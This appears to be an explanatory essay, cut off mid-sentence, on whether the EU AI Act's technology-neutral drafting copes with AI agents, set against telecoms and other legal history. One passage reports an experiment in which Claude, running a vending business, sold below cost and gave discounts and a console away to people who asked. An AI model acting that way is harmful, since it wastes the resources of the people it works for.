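# Does technology-neutral AI law survive the shift from chatbots to agents?

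## What is technology-neutral law, and how does an agent differ from a chatbot?

Technology-neutral law states its rules in terms of function, effect or purpose, without naming a particular technology. Technology-specific law ties its scope or duties to a named technology or technical feature. Many AI statutes are technology-neutral, and legislators drafted most of them before AI agents, which take many steps on a user's behalf, came into wide use. The most prominent is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024.

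The Act contains both kinds of drafting. One rule places AI systems meant for recruitment in a strictly regulated class, however the software works. Another applies to general-purpose models, the large models that developers build into many different products. It presumes that a model is capable enough to pose large-scale risks if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps). If developers learned to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the computation, the recruitment rule would still apply as before, but the computation rule would miss the new model unless the Commission designated it individually or someone changed the threshold. However, the threshold leaves less room for dispute than a test based on a product's intended purpose, because developers can count operations.

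The legislators gave the EU AI Act's central term, "AI system", a functional definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, made so that the definition would not need rewriting each time AI architectures changed. The Act is neutral only among kinds of AI, because it does not apply to other technologies. A ban on discrimination in hiring is neutral more broadly, since it binds a manager who reviews applications on paper as much as it binds a software company.

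### From drafting the letter to running the process

A chatbot answers a user's messages with text or other content and takes no action elsewhere. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools that change things outside the conversation, with little human involvement in each step.

An employer might have two hundred applications for one job. With a chatbot, an employee decides whom to turn down, types in a few facts and asks for a rejection letter. The chatbot drafts the letter, and the employee reads it, then corrects and sends it or throws it away. With an agent, the employee gives a single instruction to deal with the applications. The agent reads the inbox, ranks the applicants, sends the letters and stores the outcome to use in the next round.

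Nannini and colleagues list five features that distinguish an agent, and the agent in the hiring example has all of them. It plans by breaking the instruction into smaller tasks and ordering them. It uses outside tools, in this case the mail system and the applicant database, and they regard tool use as the critical difference from a language model on its own. It carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval each time. Its actions have effects outside the chat window, since two hundred people receive letters that the employer cannot take back. It also adjusts to results, for instance by trying another address when a message bounces. Stored memory extends this adjustment over time, so a mistaken ranking in March can influence the ranking in September.

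The difference between an agent and a chatbot is a matter of degree. With the same product, one employer may require approval of every letter and another may require none. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page of official answers for companies, acknowledges that people use the word "agent" inconsistently and that the boundary with other AI is blurry. The Act does not define "agent".

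The difference matters to a regulator because an agent can do harm without producing any single bad output. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) illustrates this with a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its model Claude a small office vending machine to run at a profit. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently enough, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Models have improved a good deal since, but the losses came from a series of small decisions, most of them unremarkable on their own, and that can happen with a better model too. When a chatbot drafts a letter, the employee who reads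 the draft is a natural checkpoint, whereas an agent's decisions go unchecked unless someone builds a checkpoint.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. It bans the riskiest practices outright. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The ninth, which the legislature added in 2026, concerns systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

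High-risk AI systems face the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or machinery, or a safety component of one, and product law already requires an outside body to assess it. It can also qualify if its provider intends it for a use within the eight sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment, credit and law enforcement. The provider must manage the system's risks, govern its data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach suitable levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before release, the provider must show that the system meets these requirements. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems.

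The hiring agent is high-risk because it ranks candidates. The Commission's own examples of high-risk AI include ordinary CV-sorting software, which has almost no autonomy. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent with the same architecture would attract only transparency duties if it summarised meeting notes. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports the Commission's draft view that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person makes the final choice. So whether a system is an agent or a chatbot does not determine whether it is high-risk. A chatbot that its maker sold for ranking candidates would be high-risk too.

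The transparency duties in Article 50 cover many systems outside the high-risk class. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Users of these systems must disclose deepfakes and any use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The remaining systems count as minimal risk, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing, updated by its research service in October 2026, describes them as unregulated by the Act.

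During the negotiations, the legislature added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems, and the Act regulates them by capability rather than use. Their providers must write technical documentation, comply with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk to the public or the EU market. Providers of those models must also evaluate them, test them with simulated attacks, report serious incidents and secure the models against intruders. The Commission notes that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as posing systemic risk. This chapter is therefore one of the few parts of the Act that directly address features typical of agents.

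Responsibility depends on role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under their own authority, except for private, non-professional use. The hiring agent might involve an AI laboratory that provides the model, a software firm that builds the agent and sells it under its own brand, and the employer, who is the deployer. Classification largely depends on the agent's "intended purpose", which the software firm sets by how it describes the agent in its manuals, advertising and technical documents. If an employer repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use after the sale, the employer legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

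The Act takes effect in stages. The dates below are from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes the 2026 changes.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of these, of the prohibitions then in force and of the general-purpose model rules |
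| 2 December 2026 | The new prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the sensitive uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

The dates in the last two rows are later than the legislature first planned. The duties for sensitive uses were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, shortly before the original deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. For the hiring agent, the prohibitions and transparency duties already apply, but the duties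 for high-risk recruitment tools do not start for another year.

The EU can adapt the AI Act without a full amendment through delegated acts, guidance and harmonised standards. A delegated act is a binding measure by which the Commission changes or adds to non-essential parts of an EU law, within limits the law sets. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission may use one to relax particular AI Act duties for products whose own safety legislation protects people equally well. Guidance, such as the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), is a regulator's published reading of the law and does not bind courts. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard tells its clients that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard. Once it is cited in the Official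 Journal, those who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### Coverage, classification and fit

The question of whether a law "covers" agents has three parts. Coverage, in the narrow sense, is whether the law applies to agents at all. Classification is whether it puts them in the right category. Fit is whether the people concerned can carry out the duties that follow.

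The answers can differ because they depend on different parts of the statute. Coverage depends on a definition, which drafters can make broad with a few general words. Classification depends on a list of uses and on what the provider says the product is for. Duties have to be concrete because somebody must run a test, write a manual or supervise a machine, so they tend to reflect the kind of product the drafters had in mind.

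Suppose the software firm sells its agent expressly for recruitment. The agent is an AI system in the high-risk class, so coverage and classification are straightforward. It is harder to say whether the Act's requirements fit it. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Gardhouse and colleagues object that many agent tasks have no standard of correctness to measure against. That objection is sound, but it applies almost as strongly to an older CV-ranking program, because there is no definitive answer to who the best applicant is. Memory creates a problem more particular to agents, because an agent that passed its assessment in January may rank people differently in June even though nobody has changed the code. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways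 its provider cannot trace.

Now suppose the firm sells a general office assistant for email and scheduling, and the employer uses it to process the applicants' inbox. The law again clearly covers the system, but this time classification may fail because the documents that define its intended purpose may never mention hiring. A law could also fail at coverage. For example, a statute that regulated only programs that converse with people would not apply to an agent that sorts applications without talking to anyone.

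### What the Commission and its critics dispute

The Commission says that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model "are sufficient to cover AI agents", and that the rules for both therefore apply. Nannini and colleagues agree about the definition, finding that an agent satisfies every element of it. The Commission adds that its thinking on agents is "only preliminary" and that the AI Office, its department for AI supervision, is watching developments.

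Several scholars think the Act's problems start after the definition. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act tacitly assumes that a system's boundaries can be drawn at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that responsibility divides neatly among people in known roles. They accept that these assumptions may work for conventional AI but call them brittle for agents. *Mind The Gap* (2026) goes further and argues that the Act's foundational flaw is its reliance on a static intended purpose, because an agent finds its own route to a goal and may take steps that nobody programmed. The paper also argues that the split between provider and deployer collapses when an agent combines components from several sources.

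Some of this criticism goes too far. *Mind The Gap* faults the Act for referring to "levels" of autonomy, but the employer who approves every letter gives the same agent less autonomy than the one who approves none. The drafters also expected products to change. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse that arises from interaction with other AI systems. A system also needs a fresh assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after release that the provider did not plan for and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. One can fairly ask whether that concept can handle an agent that changes a little every day, but that is a narrower objection than saying the Act overlooked change.

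The two sides are also largely answering different questions. The Commission's statement about definitions addresses whether the law covers agents, which the critics mostly concede. They dispute how agents are classified and whether the rules fit them, and a broad definition does not resolve either issue. Enforcement cannot settle that part of the dispute yet, because the high-risk duties for recruitment and the other sensitive uses start only in December 2027. Until then, some of the best evidence comes from older statutes whose technology changed after they were written.

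## Why do some technology-neutral laws last while others fail?

Legal scholars have argued for about twenty years over why some statutes outlast the technology their drafters knew and others do not. The question is hard to settle partly because lawyers use the word "neutral" in several senses.

### What neutrality is meant to achieve

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, points out that people who call for neutral rules often mean different things. Ohm (2010), in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws*, lists the three aims that Reed identified: making law future-proof, treating conduct alike online and offline, and encouraging people to develop and adopt the technology in question.

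The aims can conflict. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, mentions junk faxes, which cost their recipients more than junk emails do. A law that treats the two alike ignores that difference, but one that restricts faxes more heavily has to name the fax machine, which ties the law to a device that few people now own.

A drafter can clear up the confusion by choosing one aim and stating it, but a trade-off remains. General wording lasts longer but leaves people less sure what the law requires. Koops (2006) treats this trade-off as central in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* and recommends moving away from particular technologies only as far as the law stays both durable and reasonably certain. How far that is depends on the law's goal, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room the wording leaves for interpretation.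 He suggests combining abstract rules with concrete ones and reviewing the mix periodically.

*Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, a 2015 article on performance standards, describes how the uncertainty burdens companies. A company can easily follow a rule that requires a particular component. If the rule specifies only a result, the company has to guess which equipment will produce it, and small companies find this hardest. Some regulations therefore add examples of technology that complies. This is a fair reply to Koops, because the general rule can last while the examples provide certainty. Some of the trade-off remains, though, because cautious companies will buy whatever is on the list, so someone has to keep it up to date.

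### Four kinds of legal trouble

Bennett Moses argues that new technology causes legal problems because it lets people do things they could not do before, and lawmakers wrote the existing rules without those things in mind. She distinguishes four kinds of problem.

Sometimes new conduct needs its own law. *The Technology Canon* (Finnegan, 2024) gives the example of Captain Midnight, who broke into HBO's satellite signal in April 1986 to complain about its prices. Prosecutors could charge him only with transmitting without a licence, a misdemeanour. Congress responded that year by making interference with communications satellites a felony.

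New technology can make it unclear how an existing rule applies. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two different women, so a rule giving custody to "the mother" no longer had a clear meaning. A careful drafter can settle in advance whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but no drafter in 1800 could have anticipated that a child might have separate birth and genetic mothers. Courts struggled with frozen embryos for the same reason. In one Tennessee divorce, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody, the appeal court gave the couple joint control, and the state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property.

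A rule can also be clear but apply in the wrong places. American courts once admitted a business record without its author's testimony only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update records and discard the original entries, so printouts fell outside the rule until many courts changed it.

Finally, a rule can stop serving its purpose. Some American states wanted cattle to roam freely, so their statutes let farmers recover for damage by stray animals only if the land was properly fenced. Then barbed wire made fences cheap, farmers enclosed the land, and the statutes no longer kept the range open.

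A rule has a problem of coverage or classification when people can't tell how it applies, and a problem of fit when the reason for it no longer holds. Most old law has none of these problems. In a companion essay, *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (2007), Bennett Moses observes that traffic rules still apply to cars with electric windows and that no sane person would write an article calling for clarification. The scholarly literature therefore probably makes failure look more common than it is.

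### How far careful wording can go

Bennett Moses argues that better drafting solves only part of the problem, using car brakes as an example. Suppose a law requires every new car to have anti-lock brakes. That favours one product, so the drafters replace it with a maximum stopping distance on a wet road, which is fair to every kind of brake now on sale. Then a company invents a car that stops slowly but bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. The car protects life just as well but fails the test. A rule against harmful collisions on the road would allow the bouncing car but would not cover a flying one. The most general rule would be a duty to act so as to preserve human life, which no invention could make obsolete but which is too vague for manufacturers to work out how to build a car.

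The US Radio Act of 1927 is a real case of the same problem. At the time, engineers could prevent interference between stations only by putting them on separate frequencies. Techniques dating back to the 1940s let several transmitters share a frequency. Avoiding interference is still a sensible goal, but exclusive rights to a frequency are no longer the only way to achieve it. Bennett Moses concludes that Congress could not have made the law both neutral and effective in 1927.

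Neutral wording can also hide a technical assumption. *On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, a study of British identity policy, finds that neutral legal language fails to deal with abrupt technical changes, such as zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a claim about themselves without revealing the data behind it. A rule that names no product can still be written on the assumption that proving your age means showing your date of birth.

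Some goals do work when stated very generally. Bennett Moses mentions rules against accumulating market power, which should apply fairly to unforeseen technologies. She advises drafters to state the most general goal that people can still act on, and to replace shorthand such as "document" with the broader idea behind it. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) calls the AI Act's definition of an AI system "future-proof". That may be right for the definition itself, but the duties that depend on it cannot stay so general.

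### Who keeps the law up to date?

Bennett Moses therefore wants the legislature to set a broad goal and leave the detailed rules to an agency with technical staff, which would change them when they stop working. Judges would read old statutes in light of their purpose. A law reform body would look for problems in advance by listing what a new technology makes possible and checking the relevant rules and their purposes against that list. On this view, neutrality is a property of the whole legal system, and no statute can achieve it by its wording alone.

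This is probably the most useful idea in the debate, but it depends heavily on capable institutions. Bennett Moses expects an agency to change its rules faster than a legislature could. Dickinson (2026) disputes this for the United States in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that procedural demands have made rulemaking so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it and fall back on guidance and informal enforcement. An agency is also limited by the wording of the statute that created it. If the statute covers "vehicles", the agency cannot regulate people who travel some other way.

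Bennett Moses's argument relied partly on the Chevron doctrine, under which American courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The US Supreme Court overruled that doctrine in 2024. The European Commission's non-binding guidance does not fill the same role in the EU.

Judges who read a statute by its purpose can end up guessing what the Congress of 1986 would have thought of an invention it could not have imagined. Finnegan would have them look instead for the problem, or "mischief", that the statute addressed, which they can often find in sources outside the legislature. That reduces the guesswork, although judges can still describe the same problem broadly or narrowly.

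Bennett Moses argues convincingly that wording alone cannot keep a law current. Her case for institutions is weaker because it relies on the ability of agencies and courts to update the law, which does little if they don't use it.

### When neutral words reach too far

A neutral law can also last for decades and do harm. The US Copyright Act defines copies to include works fixed "by any method now known or later developed", so it covers formats that nobody had invented when Congress passed it. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) challenges the belief that this equal treatment of old and new technology is good policy. Greenberg uses the term "internal perspective" for looking at the acts of copying inside a machine instead of at what the machine delivers. Digital equipment constantly makes copies as it works, so a new technology can incur liability that an older one with the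 same result escaped.

*Technological Neutrality* (Craig, 2016) describes a Canadian case of this kind. Digital broadcasters make internal copies of works while preparing broadcasts they are already licensed to transmit. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada held that these copies were reproductions like any other, and that differences between analogue and digital practice did not justify treating them differently.

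*Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, Jake Linford's reply to Greenberg, accepts much of the criticism but blames some of the errors on judges who did not apply neutrality faithfully. Whether the Canadian judges applied neutrality faithfully depends on what it means. They followed the statute's wording but treated two technologies that did the same job differently.

Craig deals with this by separating neutrality from what she calls "technology blindness". A judge who extends the statute's words to every new medium, as in the broadcasting case, ignores differences that may matter. A judge can instead aim for equal results, as the Canadian court did in a case about music samples that customers streamed before buying. It refused to count the total number of samples against the service because that would have put digital businesses at a disadvantage. Craig would go further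 and have judges adjust the scope of rights whenever new technology upsets copyright's intended balance.

People disagree about what the balance is for. Justice Rothstein, who wrote the 2015 majority judgment, had earlier endorsed the view that neutrality exists to protect the rights of authors and others as technology evolves. Craig thinks reasoning from authors' rights hinders neutrality. She admits that each approach can serve particular interests and doubts that any law is truly neutral. Her distinction is still valuable because it separates whether a law continues to apply from whether it continues to achieve its purpose.

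### Laws that expire on purpose

Ohm goes further and argues that legislatures should sometimes write technology-specific laws and let them become obsolete, because neutral laws can stretch to cover technology that nobody debated. In government surveillance, his subject, a law about tapping telephones covers less as people move to other ways of communicating, and officials then have to go back to the legislature. Ohm calls this a "technology sunset" and prefers it to a fixed expiry date because it comes when circumstances have changed. His main cautionary example is a 1994 US wiretapping law. Congress had mostly discussed digital telephone networks, but the communications regulator extended the law to broadband and internet calls in 2005.

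Ohm also objects to treating neutrality as the default. American border officers can search a traveller's papers without suspicion, and the law professor Nathan Sales argued that neutrality called for the same rule for laptops. Civil liberties groups answered that a laptop holds so much personal information that it is more like a home than a notepad. Ohm argues that anyone deciding this has to compare the privacy risks of the two searches, and that the neutrality principle adds nothing after that comparison.

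He concedes that technology-specific laws need neutral ones behind them. When a surveillance statute expires, the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches, still applies. Without a neutral law to fall back on, a technology sunset could leave officials with no limits or no powers.

His argument also depends on who gains when a law lapses. A government has reason to ask for a surveillance power it lacks, but a company that escapes a duty has no reason to ask for it back. The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was supposed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which at the time meant copying onto digital tapes. Bennett Moses notes that when copying moved to the internet, the Act provided no compensation for most of it.

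Specific rules also invite evasion. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) uses the EU's law on genetically modified organisms to show how such rules can encourage what Dan Burk calls "perverse innovations", which comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. Most AI rules place duties on companies, so Ohm's case for expiry applies poorly to them, except where a rule authorises the state itself to use AI.

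### Should legislatures wait?

Dickinson thinks legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone. He sees people marvel at inventions, from the printing press to ChatGPT, then fear them and then regulate them. In his view, early statutes rest on guesses about how a technology will develop, and large companies are best placed to influence those statutes. One of his examples is a 2024 Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to verify users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply with such laws. Dickinson prefers the general law of contract, fraud and liability for harm, which judges develop case by case. This is an extreme form of technology neutrality, since most of these rules do not single out technology.

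The history of American railways fits his argument poorly. In 1842 a Massachusetts court held that railway workers had accepted the risks of the job, partly because it thought that making them bear the risk was the best way to keep everyone safe. Inventors later produced power brakes and automatic couplers, which put the companies in the best position to prevent accidents, but the old doctrine gave them little reason to pay for the equipment. Bennett Moses reports that only 16,287 of the 94,787 new freight cars in 1890 had train brakes. In 1893 Congress required certain safety equipment and barred companies that left it out from arguing that workers had accepted the risk.

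The general rule had lasted half a century while the facts behind it changed, and the remedy was a technology-specific statute. Dickinson could fairly answer that he allows for rare and modest legislation, and that Congress acted only after the equipment existed. But workers kept dying during the wait, and in 1891 President Benjamin Harrison was still complaining of a "fearful death rate" among railway employees.

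The timing of a law also affects who has to campaign to change it. Crootof and Ard (2021) argue in *Structuring Techlaw* that a permissive approach puts the burden on people whom a technology harms, while a precautionary one puts it on those who profit from it. The group with more political power and better organisation will find it easier to get a mistake corrected. Early regulation can entrench large companies, as Dickinson fears, but waiting can too if the people with a complaint are less organised than the companies.

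Crootof and Ard put the choice between neutral and specific wording fairly late in the process. They say lawmakers should first identify what they are unsure about: whether existing law applies, whether it still achieves its aims, or which institution should decide. Lawmakers should then choose how cautious to be, and only after that decide whether to extend an old rule, write a new one or rethink the whole regime. Wording is one way to make a new rule flexible, along with its geographic scope, its legal form and how officials carry it out.

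Extending an old rule usually means drawing an analogy. In 2013, for example, the US Supreme Court called DNA testing by mouth swab the "21st-century equivalent" of fingerprinting. Crootof and Ard want lawyers to keep re-examining such comparisons so that poor ones do not become entrenched. Their method orders the questions well but gives less help with the answers, because two legislatures could follow every step and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

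### Conditions for a lasting law

These writers disagree about how often neutral drafting is wise, but together their arguments suggest four conditions that a neutral law must meet to keep working. These conditions can be tested against the histories of telecoms, electronic signature and privacy law.

1. Its terms refer to an interest that outlasts the technology. Preventing radio interference is still a worthwhile goal, while keeping every station on its own frequency has become only one way of achieving it.
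2. It contains no hidden technical assumption. The word "mother" looked neutral until doctors could separate genetic parenthood from birth, and the legal scholar Michael Birnhack has searched privacy law for assumptions of this kind.
3. People can tell what it requires of them now. A duty to preserve human life would never go out of date, but a car manufacturer could not follow it.
4. Someone has the power to update it and uses that power. This can bring instability of its own, as when American regulators repeatedly reclassified internet access.

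## What happened to telecoms law when the internet arrived?

Telecoms law developed around the telephone, with a company carrying a voice from one place to another. From the 1990s, companies sold email, internet calls and broadband, and regulators in Europe and the United States had to decide whether their statutes already covered these services. Most of the statutory definitions named no device or network. Disputes over three of these laws lasted years, and the judgments show fairly precisely which words caused them.

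### Broadband between two definitions

US federal law treats telephone companies as "common carriers", a status with roots in the regulation of railways. A common carrier must charge reasonable and non-discriminatory rates, let other carriers connect to its network and pay into a fund for universal service. In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, distinguished "basic" services such as an ordinary telephone line from "enhanced" ones, in which a computer processes information sent over the line.

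Congress put that distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 under new names. A "telecommunications service" offers the public, for a fee, the transmission of information the user chooses between points the user specifies, "without change in the form or content". An "information service", as the U.S. Code's *Title 47* defines it, is the "offering of a capability" for storing, retrieving, processing or otherwise handling information "via telecommunications". A company is a common carrier when it provides a telecommunications service, but not when it provides an information service.

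Both definitions assume that carrying information and doing something with it are separate businesses, though neither mentions a cable or a modem. In the late 1990s those businesses were mostly separate. According to the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the appeal ruling that currently settles the matter, more than 90% of households reached the internet by dial-up. The telephone company carried the call, and a different company usually connected it to the internet. In 1998 the FCC could therefore classify internet access as an information service and DSL, a faster way of sending data down a telephone line, as a telecommunications service without anyone in the industry finding it odd.

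Then cable companies began selling the line and the internet access as one product. In 2002 the FCC classified the whole product as an information service, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that choice in *National Cable & Telecommunications Assn. v. Brand X Internet Services* (2005). The justices found the word "offering" ambiguous. A cable company might be offering only finished internet access, or it might also be offering the underlying transmission, much as a restaurant that delivers could be said to offer both transport and dinner. Under the Chevron doctrine, the justices therefore had to accept the FCC's reading if it was reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) notes that the decision also allowed the FCC to change its mind, which mattered later, provided that its new reading was also reasonable and it justified the change.

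The FCC used that freedom in a fight over net neutrality, the idea that broadband companies should not block or discriminate between lawful websites and applications. It adopted net neutrality rules in 2010 without reclassifying broadband, but in 2014 a federal appeal court in Washington held that it could impose such rules only on common carriers. The rules therefore depended on whether broadband was classified as a telecommunications service. The FCC classified it as one in 2015 under President Obama, changed it back to an information service in late 2017 under President Trump, and made it a telecommunications service again in April 2024 under President Biden. The Washington court had upheld both the 2015 and the 2017 decisions, although they contradicted each other, because under Chevron each was a permissible reading. Congress had not changed either definition during this time.

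In June 2024 the Supreme Court overruled Chevron in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* and told judges to find the best reading of a statute themselves. The Sixth Circuit did so for broadband on 2 January 2025. It first had to decide whether Brand X bound it, because the Supreme Court had said that cases decided under Chevron would stand. It concluded that this protected only the particular agency action at issue in each case, which in Brand X was the FCC's 2002 ruling on cable.

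The judges then read "offering of a capability" to mean that a company need not retrieve or process any information itself, so long as it enables its customers to do so. A broadband subscriber can retrieve a film stored on Netflix's servers, so the judges concluded that broadband is an information service. They found support in the FCC's 1980 distinction and in another part of the 1996 Act, where Congress referred to an information service that "provides access to the Internet".

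The FCC objected that the same reasoning would turn the telephone into an information service, because a caller retrieves information from whoever picks up. The court answered that "information" in the Act means something recorded, such as data on a computer, whereas a telephone line only transmits what the speaker is creating at that moment. Voicemail involves stored data, but the court treated it as an extra that doesn't change how the telephone line is classified. This is the least convincing part of the opinion, because Netflix stores the film and the broadband company delivers it unaltered, which sounds much like transmission without change in form or content. The court's reading is reasonable, but the FCC's was hardly absurd, and because the text supports both, the outcome was always going to depend on who had the final say over its meaning.

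Mobile broadband came under a separate 1993 provision, which treats a mobile service as a common carrier if it connects with "the public switched network". Congress expressly let the FCC define that term by regulation, and the FCC used this power to add internet addresses to a definition based on telephone numbers. The Sixth Circuit rejected the change because in 1993 the phrase meant the telephone network, and because "the" implied that there was only one. The FCC's explicit power to define the term did not let it go beyond what the words meant when Congress passed them.

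The law was more stable in practice than it might seem. Chief Judge Sutton of the Sixth Circuit calculated in 2024 that the information-service reading had been in place for all but three of the previous twenty-eight years. The court suspended the 2024 rules that August, while the case was pending. The FCC never wanted to treat broadband companies exactly like telephone companies. Its 2024 order waived what the government called "the bulk" of the common-carrier requirements, including rate regulation. The agency had to put broadband in the common-carrier category, where most of the duties did not suit it, to impose the few that did.

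The Sixth Circuit wrote that it could now "end the FCC's vacillations", and so far it has. It refused a rehearing in March 2025, and that August four public-interest groups decided, partly for tactical reasons, not to ask the Supreme Court to review the case. Broadband Breakfast's *Public Interest Groups Won't Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now* (2025) quotes one of their lawyers as saying that the ruling conflicts with decisions of two other appeal courts and that the groups expect to bring the issue back. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the FCC probably cannot override them because it has so little authority over information services.

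Congress could settle the question by amending the Act, but witnesses at a March 2026 House hearing to mark the Act's thirtieth anniversary disagreed about how. Wood (2026), of the advocacy group Free Press, asked for a solid legal basis for public oversight of broadband. Thierer (2026), of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the sector remains over-regulated.

### Who conveys the signal?

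The European Union had one main definition where the United States had two. Under its Framework Directive of 2002, an "electronic communications service" was one normally provided for payment that consisted "wholly or mainly in the conveyance of signals on electronic communications networks". This definition treats copper, fibre and radio alike, but it depends on how the service works technically rather than on what customers use it for.

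Two national regulators applied the definition to internet companies. In July 2012, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2020), the German network regulator asked Google to register Gmail as a telecoms service. A court in Cologne agreed, and in 2018 the appeal court in Münster referred the question to the Court of Justice of the EU. In May 2016 the Belgian regulator fined Skype for refusing to register SkypeOut, a paid feature that let people call ordinary telephone numbers from a computer or smartphone. The Court of Justice decided the two cases eight days apart in June 2019.

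Both services depended on other companies' networks, so the judges needed a way to decide which company counted as conveying the signals. They built on a 2014 judgment that had looked at who was responsible to the customer for transmitting them.

A SkypeOut call begins on the open internet, where the caller's internet provider carries it. Skype could not take the call into the public telephone network alone, so it had contracts with telecoms operators that could send calls into that network and connect them to ordinary telephones. SCL's *Court of Justice rules VoIP services can be an electronic communications service* (2019) explains that the Court relied on these contracts and on the fact that Skype charged for the calls. Skype had sold its customers a connection and arranged for other companies to supply it, so the service consisted mainly in conveying signals, even though Skype owned none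 of the telephone lines.

The Court accepted that Gmail also did some conveying, because Google's servers split messages into packets of data, send them onto the internet and receive packets from it. But it held that this was not enough to make Gmail "wholly or mainly" a conveyance service. According to Lexgo's *Gmail not a telecom operator under EU law*, the signals that make web-based email work are essentially conveyed by the sender's and recipient's internet providers and the operators of the networks in between, so they are responsible for the conveyance. Google also ran some networks of its own, and the law firm Wiggin notes that it might have had to register for those. The Court held that running them did not turn every web service Google offered into a telecoms service.

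Gmail fell outside the law even though Google owned networks, while SkypeOut fell inside it even though Skype paid other companies for access to theirs. This follows from a test based on responsibility for conveyance, but it makes less sense to a customer who uses both services to contact people. The difference mattered to the companies because registration brought other obligations. The law firm Eubelius, in *SkypeOut is subject to the Electronic Communications Act* (2019), lists duties on security, data protection and access to emergency services. Messaging apps remained in doubt, although Bird & Bird's *The Gmail judgment of the Court of Justice* predicted that regulators would struggle to bring them within the old definition.

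By the time the Court ruled, the EU legislature had already replaced the test. The European Electronic Communications Code, adopted in December 2018, keeps the conveyance of signals as one type of electronic communications service and adds "interpersonal communications services" as another. These services let people exchange information directly with a limited number of recipients they choose, and they qualify regardless of who carries the signal. McKenna, writing with a colleague for the law firm Matheson, expected both Gmail and Skype to fit the new category. The Code replaced the 2002 directive on 21 December 2020, ten months after the Münster court closed the Gmail case in Google's favour.

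The Code also places lighter obligations on services that do not use public telephone numbers, so an email provider does not have all the duties of a telephone company. The new definition also assumes that communication takes place between persons, and lawyers may yet dispute whether it covers exchanges in which one party is software.

### Robocalls, from number generators to cloned voices

The US Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act in 1991 in response to nuisance calls from telemarketers. The Act requires callers to have a person's consent before they ring a mobile phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Congress defined the dialling system by a component, as equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. The rule on voices depends instead on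 what the person who answers hears.

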